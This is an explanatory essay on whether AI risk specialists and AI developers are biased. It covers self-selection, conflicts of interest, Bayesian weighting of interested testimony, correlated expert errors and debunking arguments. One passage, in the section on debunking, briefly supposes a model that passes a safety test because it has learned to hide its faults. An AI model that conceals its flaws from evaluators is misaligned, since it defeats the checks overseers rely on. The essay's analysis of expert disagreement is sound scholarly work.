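# Self-selection, motivated reasoning and conflicts of interest among AI risk specialists

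## The charge of bias and whom it concerns

AI risk specialists mainly study or try to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them think AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which the field calls an existential risk. Critics say these specialists are badly placed to judge the danger. They may have entered the field because they were already worried, they move in the same circles, a few donors pay many of them, and their work would matter much less if the danger turned out to be small. Other critics make a similar complaint about the companies that build AI, which stand to lose a great deal if the danger is real. How much these facts should change an outsider's opinion depends on which bias the critic means, in whom, and about which claim.

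### The groups

AI risk specialists work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, as well as at AI companies. Many came from two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, EA has come to rank AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity's existence. The other is the rationalist community, a network around the website LessWrong whose members care about reasoning well and took up AI risk early.

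The field's main funder is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In announcing its new name, it claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on, and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy counts the effective altruism community among those causes, so the same organization funds both the research field and a movement from which the field recruits.

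Machine-learning researchers at large are a much bigger group who publish at the main AI conferences. Most work on topics other than catastrophic risk, and many are academics without company backing. AI developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

These groups overlap. Scott Alexander (2026), himself a well-known rationalist blogger, points in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, is a researcher at Anthropic. Specialists employed by AI developers have careers that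 depend on the danger of AI and employers whose business depends on selling it, so it is hard to guess which way their interests would bias them.

### Four charges

Four complaints go by the name of bias, and evidence for one of them is usually not evidence for the others.

Self-selection means that people enter a field, or answer a survey, because of what they already believe. Alexander made this point in an older post, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, about a survey of people working in AI safety and governance. The respondents had built careers on their concern, and on average they were more worried than the AI researchers in earlier surveys. Self-selection raises the specialists' average estimate of the risk even if every specialist reasons honestly, because people who found the arguments unconvincing went into other work. It also lowers the average among people outside the field,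 because a programmer or professional forecaster who was convinced may have changed jobs and so left the group that critics compare the specialists with.

Demonstrating self-selection would require a record of what people thought before they chose their field, or the opinions of people who studied the arguments but did not specialise. A correlation between specialising and worrying is not enough, since study could cause the worry. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final aims. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. One would expect this pattern equally whether learning the arguments persuades people or only people inclined to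 worry learn them.

Selection can act on arguments as well as on people. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) lists selection in "which arguments are discovered and distributed" among his reasons for distrusting very high estimates of the risk, though he still considers the risk important. If many clever people spend years looking for ways AI could go wrong, and hardly anyone is paid to look for reasons it won't, the available arguments will be lopsided even if each one is decent.

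Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence, usually without realising it, in favour of the conclusion one wants. Its effect on estimates of AI risk is less obvious than either side tends to assume, because it depends on what people want. A specialist who wants her life's work to matter may overestimate the risk, but presumably she also wants to live, which would lower her estimate. An engineer at an AI developer may want to believe that his product is harmless, or that it is the most momentous ever built. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suspected the desire for importance in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He said of worried AI builders what John von Neumann had said of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes the risk very seriously, argued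 in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most people, including AI researchers, underrate the danger because of optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less exposed to bad outcomes.

A belief can suit the person who holds it and still be true, so its convenience does not establish motivated reasoning. A double standard would be better evidence. An experimenter can test for one by showing people versions of a study that have the same method but opposite results, and seeing whether they criticize the method only when they dislike the result.

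A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money or a personal tie, that could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Payroll records, grant databases and shareholder lists can show whether one exists. Whether it has changed anyone's conclusions is harder to establish and requires comparing people who have the interest with people who don't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites such a comparison from medicine. Among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies, though the companies may simply have sponsored better drugs. A salary for studying a danger should push estimates of it up, while shares in a company that regulators might restrain should push them down, unless talk of danger helps to sell the product.

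The charge of bias can apply to evidence as well as to people. AI Impacts, the organisation behind a large survey of AI researchers about extinction risk, took money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, and some researchers told Scientific American's reporter that the questions leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think. Her reply is relevant to whether the conflict of interest biased the survey, but doesn't remove the conflict.

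One charge is that the specialists are too alike in training, values and social circle. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in existential risk research, make it in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They argue that a "techno-utopian approach", built on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, dominates the field and does not represent the values of most people. (Transhumanists hope to enhance human beings through technology; longtermists believe the fate of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now.) Some researchers in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, go further. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects their accusations, which include elitism and an ideology with roots in eugenics.

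Homogeneity can bias a group's estimates in either direction. If members share a mistaken assumption, it shifts all their estimates the same way, and their close agreement makes the group look better informed than it is. Demographic figures are only weak evidence of shared assumptions. Stronger evidence would come from tracing members' opinions back to the same few writings, or from asking capable people from a different background the same question and seeing whether they reach a different answer.

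### The charge from both sides

Andreessen's essay for a16z makes the bluntest case against specialists. He uses the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers", in which sincere reformers supported Prohibition alongside smugglers who profited from it, and counts much of the AI safety profession among the smugglers: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately." His firm invests in AI companies, so he is open to the same charge of financial interest. To his credit, he also writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits, which he then attempts.

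Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, accuses the industry of the opposite fault. Kumar (2025), in *The people who control AI are oligarchs*, quotes him: "Many of the people in big companies, I think, are downplaying the risk publicly." In Toronto the same year, he compared technology companies that resist AI rules to oil companies that oppose environmental oversight (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). Yampolskiy thinks the developers' conflict of interest is so plain that any ethics panel would flag it.

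Critics also accuse AI developers of exaggerating the danger. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI and civilisational disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes much the same case. Alexander, who rejects the accusation, identifies three versions of it: that companies talk up danger to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from present harms, or to encourage rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

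Part of his answer is that Amodei and others gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. For Amodei, the 2013 record is good evidence of this, and his belief is unlikely to have come from an interest in a share price. But the record also shows him talking with Yudkowsky and other AI safety enthusiasts years before Anthropic existed, which leaves him open to the charges of self-selection and homogeneity.

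Developers could in principle both downplay and exaggerate the danger, since companies differ and even one company may want to seem formidable to investors and harmless to legislators. But if a critic reads reassurance as a cover-up and alarm as marketing, no statement by a developer could contradict the critic's theory. The charge that specialists are biased by their jobs and reputations has the same weakness, and anyone can make it against sceptics too. Testing either charge requires evidence beyond the statements themselves, such as what people said before they had a financial interest, or what they did when speaking up was against their own interests.

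### Why listeners look at the speaker

In most fields an outsider could ignore the charge of bias and check the experts' results. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks the track record may be the best of these. Most people cannot assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but anyone can see on the day whether it was right.

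No AI catastrophe of the kind the specialists fear has happened, and years without one are weak evidence about whose forecast is better. Hubinger puts the probability of catastrophe within a decade at 10%. If a sceptic puts it at 1%, a decade without catastrophe has a probability of 90% by Hubinger's estimate and 99% by the sceptic's. Such a decade would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so a listener who began by finding the two equally credible would end at about 52 to 48 in the sceptic's favour. If the catastrophe does come, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. People have track records on nearer questions, such as how fast AI would improve, but someone could be right about those and wrong about extinction.

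The other kinds of evidence are also weak here. The arguments are partly technical, agreement means less if people took their views from the same source, and people dispute whose credentials count. That leaves the speaker's position, which is easy to learn but also easy to misuse. When the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Prospect complained that the coverage assumed the people who make the technology must know best and so hardly examined where his claims came from. Others treated the warnings' origin in the industry as a reason to dismiss them.

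Goldman's rule is that a layperson with excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no such evidence about a rival, and nothing else to go on should trust the rival. The rule doesn't help when every expert has a stake. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do if all of the experts may be biased or have interests unlike his own. He suspects that this is the usual situation, and it is certainly the situation with AI risk.

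### Three kinds of claim

How likely a catastrophe is, how much weight it should get relative to other problems, and what people should do about it are separate questions. A bias that affects the answer to one may not affect the answers to the others.

The likelihood of catastrophe is a question of fact, though a hard one to answer. Self-selection and motivated reasoning are the most direct threats to an accurate answer, because they can shift an estimate without anyone noticing.

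How much priority to give extinction risk depends partly on values. Critics often grant that the danger is possible but object that it draws attention away from harms already under way. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American's reporter that people were using talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" for more urgent issues, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats distraction as one of the arguments that a philosopher should analyze carefully. AI researchers' estimates of the risk can also differ from their priorities. Over half of the 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey that Alexander cites put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Yet Karanam, who read thousands of AI researchers' written reflections for a study at University College London, found that existential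 risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and only 3% of researchers were most worried about it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but their results are compatible because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

Interests matter most in policy, since any rule about AI makes some people richer and others poorer. A licensing scheme could protect large developers from competition, a pause would cost them revenue, and a new government institute would hire specialists. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* reports the complaint that political advisers with conflicts of interest have tried to shape AI legislation to suit a narrow group. Proof that an adviser profits from a licensing scheme is a reason to examine the scheme closely, but it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

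The three are hard to keep apart because the usual vocabulary mixes them. According to Cremer and Kemp, the dominant approach defines existential risk in terms of the loss of a very large quantity of value, so the definition already contains a view of what is valuable. Two people could then agree on every event they expect in the coming century and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe. For that reason, Cremer and Kemp propose studying the ethics of extinction separately from how extinction might happen.

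## How selection, interest and shared sources change the weight of an opinion

Probability theory can show how much less an opinion about the likelihood of a catastrophe should count when the person holding it is self-selected, has a stake in the answer, or learned it from the same sources as everyone else. The size of the reduction depends on a few quantities that are easy to define but mostly hard to measure.

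### Selection into the field

Suppose a hypothetical 10,000 AI researchers have each given some thought to the probability of an AI catastrophe. A thousand put it at 25%, 3,000 at 5% and 6,000 at 0.5%, so their median estimate is 0.5% and their mean is 4.3%. Then 10% of the first group, 1% of the second and 0.1% of the third change careers to work on AI risk. The new field has 100 + 30 + 6 = 136 members, with a median estimate of 25%, fifty times that of the original 10,000, and a mean of 19.5%. The estimates differ only because the more worried researchers were more likely to change careers, since nobody has learned anything, changed their mind or reasoned badly.

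In a second invented world, the same 10,000 researchers enter the field at a rate of 1.36% whatever they believe. The 136 entrants are at first a fair sample of the profession, with 14 at 25%, 41 at 5% and 81 at 0.5%. After studying the subject for some years, 86 of them (75 from the lowest group and 11 from the middle one) move to 25%.

| Estimate of catastrophe | All researchers | Field in world 1 (selection) | Field in world 2, on entry | Field in world 2, after study |
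|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 100 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 30 | 41 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 6 | 81 | 6 |

A survey of the field gives the same result in both worlds. Also surveying people who stayed out of the field would hardly help, because 9.1% of them estimate the risk at 25% in the first world and 10.0% in the second, a difference too small for a survey of a few hundred people to detect.

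An outsider should react very differently to the two worlds. In the first, the specialists know nothing that their former colleagues don't, and their median estimate mostly reflects who applied for the jobs. In the second, most of the people who looked into the question carefully became more worried. That is a reason to defer to them, but not a conclusive one, because one-sided reading or new friends can also change people's minds.

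The same problem comes up wherever people choose their own specialty. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares AI risk with the philosophy of religion. Most specialists in that field are theists, but one can't infer from this that most philosophers are. One can't tell from the percentage of theists among the specialists whether the arguments for God look better on close study or believers are more likely to choose the subject.

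Asking the same people before and after they enter the field would settle the question. In the first world, all 100 of the specialists now at 25% would have given that answer beforehand, and in the second only 14 would have. But they have to be asked before they first meet the arguments, which can be years before they take a job. Someone who reads about AI risk as a student, becomes convinced and then applies to a research institute will already say 25% on her first day at work. A survey that began that day would count her as selected when she had been persuaded.

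The follow-up also has to include people who leave. Suppose 200 people enter the field with a risk estimate of 5%. After studying the subject, half raise their estimate to 10%, while the other half lower theirs to 1%, lose interest and leave. Everyone who stays has doubled their estimate, so a researcher who interviewed only them would conclude that study makes people more worried. Among all 200, the average rose from 5% to 5.5%.

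### Correcting for selection

An analyst who knew the entry rates could undo the selection in the first world by weighting each specialist by the inverse of the entry rate for people who share their opinion. Each specialist at 25% would stand for 10 researchers, each at 5% for 100, and each at 0.5% for 1,000. The weighted counts would be 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000, which match the original profession, and the median would return to 0.5%. Survey statisticians use the same method when some kinds of people are more likely to respond than others.

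In practice the analyst doesn't know the rates, and the result is sensitive to them. If she guessed 10%, 3% and 1%, she would be right that worried people enter more often but would understate by how much. Her weighted counts would be 1,000, 1,000 and 600, with a median of 5%, ten times too high. Even with the right rates, six people would represent 6,000. By chance the field might have recruited four or nine of them instead, and the estimate of the unworried group would then be 4,000 or 9,000. If people at 0.5% never entered, weighting could not account for them.

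Correcting for selection makes the estimate worse if there was no selection. In the second world, the same weights would give a median of 0.5% and discard everything the 136 had learned. An analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the survey about which world she is in before she corrects anything.

### Selection out of the comparison groups

When worried people leave a group to work on AI risk, the average estimate in that group falls, by an amount that depends on how many leave. In the first invented world, the 136 departures lower the mean of the remaining 9,864 researchers only from 4.3% to 4.1%. The effect can be larger in a small group. Suppose that 20 of 100 generalist forecasters, also invented, put catastrophe at 25% and the other 80 put it at 1%. If half of the worried ones go to work on AI risk, the mean among those who remain falls from 5.8% to 3.7%. The median is 1% before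 and after, so a report that gives only medians would not show the change. A large gap between specialists and real forecasters (discussed in the sections on surveys and forecasting tournaments) could therefore exist partly because the same career moves raise the specialists' average and lower the forecasters'. But departures can explain much of the gap only if a sizeable share of the forecasters changed careers, which could be checked by tracing former members.

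AI developers' staff are selected as well. People who think building advanced AI is too dangerous mostly won't take a job doing it. Suppose developers offer jobs to 1,000 engineers, 700 of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 300 at 30%, and that half of the first group accept but only a tenth of the second. The 380 who join have a mean estimate of 3.3%, compared with 9.7% among everyone who got an offer. If the developers then polled their staff and announced that the people closest to the technology were fairly relaxed, they would be reporting the poll accurately, but the low average would largely reflect who had turned the job down.

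Some worried people join a developer to make its systems safer. Hubinger works at Anthropic even though his risk estimate is above 10%. A company that recruits many such people could have a staff more worried than the profession as a whole, so the direction of the bias may differ between developers, and even between one developer's safety and sales teams.

Listeners also select which opinions they hear. People who think the risk is negligible seldom estimate it, and anyone who listens only to those who have written at length about AI catastrophe excludes most of the people who considered the idea briefly and found it unconvincing. Excluding them may still be sensible, because they gave the question little thought, but the remaining estimates will be higher than those of an equally able group who studied the question without volunteering to.

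### Interest and the value of testimony

A speaker's stake in the answer changes how much a listener can learn from a statement, even a true one. Suppose a developer says that its new system is safe. To use invented numbers, say it would make this statement with probability 0.95 if the system were safe and 0.8 if it were not, since it has the system to sell either way. Out of 2,000 such systems, half of them safe, the developer would vouch for 950 safe ones and 800 unsafe ones. About 54% of the systems it vouched for would be safe, so a listener who began at 50% should move only to 54% after hearing the statement.

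The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The listener multiplies his prior odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would say this if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would say it if the claim were false. The developer's reassurance has a ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. A ratio of 1 would leave the listener's odds unchanged.

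Now suppose an executive at the same company warns in public that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and the company loses customers as a result. Most executives would keep quiet even if the danger were real, so we can assume the probability of a warning is 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. The ratio is 10, which raises the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 91%. This is why people give special credit to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if others believe it.

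A warning deserves less credit if it also brings a benefit, such as publicity or a regulation that burdens smaller rivals, because some executives would then issue it without good cause. If the probability of a warning when there is no danger rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the ratio falls to 2, which takes even odds only to 67%. Much of the argument over whether developers' warnings are marketing is about this probability. Showing that a warning was good for business raises the probability, but the warning keeps some value as long as it would be more likely if the danger were real.

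Even odds are only a convenient starting point. A listener who began at 5% would end at 34% after the costly warning and at about 10% after the one that also pays. Silence is weak evidence against the danger. If executives rarely warn even when the danger is real, silence has a ratio of 0.8/0.98, which lowers a probability of 50% to 45%.

The same calculation applies to a specialist whose salary depends on the danger. If she would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were serious and 0.8 if it were not, her warning provides exactly as little evidence as the developer's reassurance. Her saying that the risk is small would be much stronger evidence. She would say so with probability 0.2 if the risk were small and 0.05 if it were not, so a listener who began at even odds should now be 80% confident that the risk is small.

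So a biased adviser can be worth consulting. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes this case for foreign policy, following a model of political advice that Calvert published in 1985. When an adviser with a known leaning recommends against that leaning, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have told him. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a neutral adviser is right 70% of the time. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 70% after the neutral adviser's warning, but only to 54% after the specialist's. If the neutral adviser says the risk is small, the listener should be 70% confident that it is, compared with 80% if the specialist says so. But the specialist will seldom say so, and this listener would hear it from her one time in eight.

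A sacrifice shows that a speaker means what she says, but a listener still has to ask how good her judgement is. Suppose an engineer comes to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.4 if it is not, and that only believers resign in protest. The share of believers who resign appears in both halves of the likelihood ratio and cancels, leaving 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Her resignation therefore raises a listener's probability that the danger is real from 50% to only 60%. The executive's ratio of 10 depended on assuming that he could very reliably tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

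The fear of seeming biased can make even an unbiased person's testimony less informative. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises but knows that he suspects some advisers of bias. If she tells the truth and it matches what a biased adviser would say, she loses credibility that she may need later. If she cares enough about her reputation, then in equilibrium what she says doesn't depend on what she knows, so it conveys no information. An academic who privately thinks AI is dangerous but doesn't want colleagues to take her for a crank is in roughly this position, and so is an employee of an AI safety organization who has begun to have doubts.

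### Shared sources

If several speakers make the same claim independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Reassurances from ten companies, each with a ratio of 1.19, would raise a probability from 50% to 85%. If all ten companies copied the statement from their trade association, their reassurances would count as only one. Most groups of experts fall between these extremes, and the standard way to measure where is to calculate how many fully independent experts would be as informative as the group.

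Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity. Their errors have the same variance, s², and any two experts' errors have correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The sum of the n errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs²: the first part comes from the individual errors and the second from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent experts would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

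m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts count as 100/30.7, or about 3. With 0.05 they count as 100/5.95, or about 17.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | No number can count as more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarise the result by saying that consulting one more correlated expert will usually add very little.

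*Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper on how to reward experts for explaining themselves, also applies a version of the formula to testimony. In its model, a listener adds up the logarithms of n experts' likelihood ratios and divides the total by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the experts. Ten independent experts with a ratio of 2 each would raise the listener's probability from 50% to 99.9%. With a correlation of 0.3, they would raise it only to 87%, and a thousand more experts of the same kind wouldn't raise it above 91%.

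Researchers have measured such correlations in groups whose answers they could check. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether experts on panels run by Delft University of Technology guessed above or below the true value. In a panel of eight for a joint American and European nuclear safety study, the average correlation was about 0.55. All eight guessed too low on 8 of the 23 test questions, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. Another panel, of five property investors, had an average correlation of 0.32. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels, which they thought was less often than many people would expect, but the panels with few test questions gave them little chance of detecting dependence.

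AI models used as judges show the same effect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five models by prompting each in two ways, and had them choose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. A group can also be highly competent but have little independence. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they largely made the same mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges.

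Experts' opinions can be correlated for legitimate reasons. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available clues plus random error, so two experts who see the same clues and weigh them alike can differ only by that error. If AI risk specialists have read the same few books and watched the same benchmarks, one would expect them to agree closely even if none of them deferred to the others. Deference makes matters worse, because social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate, according to earlier research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

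### What the formula leaves out

The formula for m applies to a simple average of estimates from equally good experts, with every pair equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler focus especially on errors with a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which poorly describes estimates that range from 0.01% to 99%. Three further conditions matter for AI risk.

Averaging specialists' opinions brings a listener close to the truth only if their errors average out to zero. A motive that all the specialists share would shift the average of a million opinions as much as it shifts one. A listener can use the effective number of independent opinions to estimate how much random error is left after averaging, but not to tell whether the whole group leans one way.

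For their agreement to count as evidence, the experts also mustn't have been selected for their opinions. In the first invented world, 100 of the 136 specialists agree on 25% because people with that opinion were the ones who applied. Their agreement would be worthless as evidence even if all 100 had formed their opinions independently.

Finally, r is a correlation between errors, and agreement alone doesn't reveal it. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, but experts who were all correct would also agree perfectly. Separating shared error from shared knowledge requires the true answers, which nobody has for extinction. Researchers could measure r on shorter-term questions about AI progress and assume that it carries over. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that in panels whose answers were later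 checked, the level of agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel did, which is a reason not to treat agreement as strong evidence for or against a panel's accuracy.

How a listener combines experts' opinions matters a great deal when some pairs are much more correlated than others. In a hypothetical group of 100 equally good experts, 80 belong to one community and have errors correlated at 0.5, while the other 20 are independent of them and of each other. A simple average of all 100 is about as informative as 3 independent experts, because the 80 dominate it. A listener who knew the correlations could count the 80 as 2 independent experts and add the other 20, for the equivalent of 22.

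This favours consulting people outside the community, even if they know somewhat less. Broomell and Budescu credit Hogarth with showing in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can be better than adding the most accurate one available. Hossain and colleagues' results with models as judges partly support this. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five much weaker ones raised that number to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three strongest models voting alone reached 93.3%, so the added independence did not fully make up for the weaker models' errors.

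## Whether a biased origin discredits a belief

A discount for bias still leaves the specialists' opinion worth something. A more ambitious critic would say that it is worth nothing once people know where it came from. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Against AI risk specialists, it goes like this:

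1. AI risk specialists think the risk is high because of their temperament, the company they keep or the way they earn their living.
2. Those causes would have led them to the same belief whether or not the risk was high.
3. If people would have held a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.
4. So the specialists' belief has no authority, and nobody else should think the risk higher because specialists do.

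The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is hard to deny because it describes a speaker whose likelihood ratio is 1. Premises 1 and 2 are much more doubtful. They are claims about the life histories of a large and varied group, and they are probably true of only some members.

### What the argument could establish

Even a sound debunking argument would leave open whether AI is dangerous. Concluding that a belief is false because it has a disreputable origin is called the genetic fallacy. If a hiker says a mushroom is poisonous because he dreamt it, the dream gives his companions no reason to think the mushroom is either poisonous or safe. They should keep whatever view they had before he spoke and look the mushroom up in a field guide.

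Suppose a listener put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and raised it to 34% after hearing the specialists. If he then decides that their opinion has no authority, he should go back to 5%. A critic who thinks he should go down to 0.1% needs a further argument about AI itself.

The debunker also has to show that the specialists' belief has a cause but no good grounds. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of a belief that has both. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory partly causes the belief, but it also supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Similarly, a specialist may have come to worry about AI because a friend lent her a book. The friendship explains how she came across the book's argument, but the argument may still be a good reason to worry.

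### Did temperament, company or pay cause the belief?

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what a person needs to know before dismissing an opponent as biased. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But suppose he is also a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that tends to counteract the bias, and thinks you would then have no good reason to call the father biased.

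So a critic needs grounds for thinking that some factor tends to bias judgements on the question and that it applies to this person. She also needs to have looked properly for anything that might offset it. Ballantyne doubts that people usually do so, because when someone disagrees with them they search only for signs of bias.

Many specialists are paid to work on AI risk, so the second condition is easy to meet. Whether their pay distorts their estimates of extinction risk in particular is an empirical question. Other factors could offset any such bias. An engineer has a weaker financial motive if she could earn more at an AI developer, and a researcher who publishes the best objections to her own view, as Katja Grace says she has done, shows some sign of trying to be fair.

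Members of the rationalist community might claim another enlightening factor, since many of them have spent years reading about cognitive bias. The psychology that Ballantyne reviews gives this claim little support. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke studied how people try to correct their own biases, and were pessimistic about the results even for trained psychologists who knew the research. One standard exercise, arguing against one's first judgement, sometimes leaves people more convinced of it. Expertise in the subject may not help much either. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If he is right, this also applies to experts who are sceptical of AI risk.

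A listener can have reason to discount testimony even when no individual is biased. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer has searched for experts who support her side. The witness may be honest and careful, but the jury would never have heard from him if he had disagreed. A foundation that looks for people who are worried about AI and pays them to write about it has a similar effect on what the public reads. This version of the charge can hold even if premise 1 is false, because it is about how the speakers were chosen, not why they believe what they say.

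Some people skip these steps and infer bias from the disagreement itself. They reason that the risk is obviously negligible, so anyone who worries about it must have an ulterior motive. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and objects that it would let anyone reject any opponent, even one who knew more. A specialist who attributes all scepticism to denial makes the same mistake.

### Would they have believed it anyway?

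Premise 2 is that the causes of the belief don't track the truth. This does not follow from the fact that luck shaped someone's life. A woman who studied chemistry only because her aunt taught it would probably know little about the periodic table if her aunt had been someone else, but she is still a good person to ask about it.

Anxiety, friends and a salary could each bring someone's beliefs about AI risk closer to the truth or further from it. Anxious people see dangers that do not exist, but they also notice some real ones early. Friends pass on accurate information as well as errors. A salary gives a researcher a motive to find the danger important, but it also gives her time to study it, which most people who dismiss the danger have never had.

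A more useful question is whether the specialists would have worried less if AI systems had proved easy to understand and control. Someone who lowers her estimate of the risk after reassuring results and raises it after worrying ones has a belief that responds to evidence, whatever first drew her to the subject. Premise 2 fits a specialist who treats every result as bad news. When a model fails a safety test, he says that the danger is real, and when it passes, he says that it has learned to hide its faults. Either claim could be true in a given case, but both outcomes can't be grounds for more worry, because then he should have been more worried before the test. Specialists' dated public statements would often show how they respond to evidence.

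Premise 2 could hold for most specialists and the field could still be a useful source. Imagine 100 specialists, 80 of whom would be alarmed whatever the facts. Among the other 20, the number alarmed would be 16 if the danger were real and 4 if it were not. A specialist picked at random would then be alarmed with probability 0.96 if the danger were real and 0.84 if it were not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. But for each of the 20 who respond to evidence, the ratio would be 4, so a listener who could identify them would do better to look for them than to dismiss all 100.

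### The case of philosophers of religion

Nearly everyone can see the selection in philosophy of religion. In the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, specialists in the subject were far more likely than other philosophers to be theists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 15% of all philosophers and 70% of the specialists are theists. If the whole difference comes from who chooses the subject, theists must be about 13 times as likely as other philosophers to choose it. If it comes entirely from study, about 65% of the non-theists who take up the subject must become theists.

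The first explanation is much more plausible. A theist has an obvious reason to spend a career on questions about God, while an atheist may think there is little left to study. Conversion on such a scale would be very surprising. An outsider therefore learns little about whether God exists from the share of specialists who believe it.

But he doesn't learn that there is no God either, and the arguments of theist philosophers don't become worse because theists wrote them. A philosopher who rejects the argument from design has to say which step fails, and pointing out that its author is religious isn't enough.

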